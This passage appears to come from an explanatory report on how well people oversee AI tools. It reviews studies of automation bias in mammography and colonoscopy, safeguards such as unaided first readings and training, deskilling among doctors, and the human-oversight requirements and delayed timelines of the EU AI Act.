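ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, came closer to isolating the AI's contribution. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and an examination with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than the usual double reading. The AI could add cases to the discussion but couldn't influence or replace the first two readings.

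The main drawback of a trial like MASAI for AI oversight is its length. The trial tested one version of the software, and almost five years passed between the first enrolment and the final results. A developer whose models and detectors change every few months would need shorter tests, repeated for each new version.

### Safeguards and their costs

In MASAI, radiologists looked before they saw the marks, and the experiments with students and apartment prices described earlier also support that order. But it takes more time. The radiologists studied by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues read 38% faster with AI, and would have lost most of that saving if they had to finish an unaided reading first. Readers who know that marks are coming may also still not look carefully the first time.

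Changing the timing or wording of an AI's output often does little. In *From Text to Trust*, people predicted incomes and repeat offending with an AI's help, and some also saw an analysis written by a language model. The analysis did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, whether it was shown step by step or all at once. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several additions to an AI's advice, including questions that prompted people to reflect on the advice. People still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

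Showing people examples of a tool's mistakes before they use it seems promising, but the evidence is indirect. The radiologists Dratsch and colleagues studied followed many wrong suggestions after seeing only correct ones. Skitka explained automation bias to people without showing them examples, and this reduced only errors of commission. To test the remedy directly, an experimenter could show one group ten correct examples and another group seven correct and three wrong, then compare how the groups handle the same later cases. The experimenter should also count how often people reject correct advice, because a memorable failure could make them distrust a good tool.

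Longer training has also left people vulnerable to bad AI advice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI. The experimenters randomly gave some of them error-free suggestions from a language model, and gave others suggestions with serious mistakes in three of six cases. The physicians who received the mistakes reasoned less accurately, although they could choose when to consult the model. The course therefore didn't make the group immune, but the trial can't show whether it helped at all, because it had no untrained physicians. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points to other recent work in which AI support seemed to help more when it came with such training. Both findings could be true, since training might help people use good advice without helping them spot bad advice.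 An experiment that varied both the training and the errors could test this.

Most experiments with these safeguards last an hour or two, but oversight is ongoing work. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their corrections had any effect. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more interesting, and a way to share examples with other tutors made it less isolated, but no change to the interface resolved the tutors' doubts about whether their work mattered. The researchers studied the tutors' experience, not their accuracy, but bored reviewers who see no results are unlikely to stay careful, and a short test wouldn't reveal that.

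### Losing skill without the tool

A tool can also lower the baseline, which is the monitor's accuracy without the tool. In colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and their detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI that highlights possible growths on the screen helps while it is on. In one randomized trial with 685 patients, it raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

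Budzyń and colleagues (2025), as Sánchez recounts, compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations before to 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Sánchez calls this an early signal and objects that patients weren't assigned at random, each period lasted only three months, and the season or the mix of patients may have changed. A change in the mix of patients is a serious concern, because once the AI was available, doctors may have used it for the patients most likely to have adenomas and examined the others without it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between patients and still found a lower rate, but the adjustment can't account for differences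 they didn't measure. The study also can't show whether any loss would last, or whether the doctors had lost skill or were just paying less attention.

If the loss is real, later tests will overstate how much the tool helps. Suppose monitors detect 28% of problems before they get a tool. After months of use, they detect 22% without it and 30% with it. A test at that point would show a gain of eight percentage points from the tool, but the monitors are only two points better than they were at the start. An overseer therefore needs to test monitors before they get the tool, and regularly without it afterwards. During those later sessions, someone may miss a real problem that the tool would have caught. Replaying old cases avoids that risk, although people may try harder when they know it is a test.

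### What the EU will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on a system's output (automation bias), and must be able to disregard or override that output.

The trial with trained physicians suggests that awareness may not be enough. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to compare overseers' accuracy with and without a tool. Gaube and colleagues propose a more demanding standard, under which oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish three levels of success: taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and working with it to do better than either could alone. They also warn that overseers can introduce errors. Detecting these requires checking the decisions that people changed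 as well as the ones they let through.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into products from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists AI used in employment, education and law enforcement in the first group, and medical devices in the second. Software that reads mammograms would normally be in the second group.
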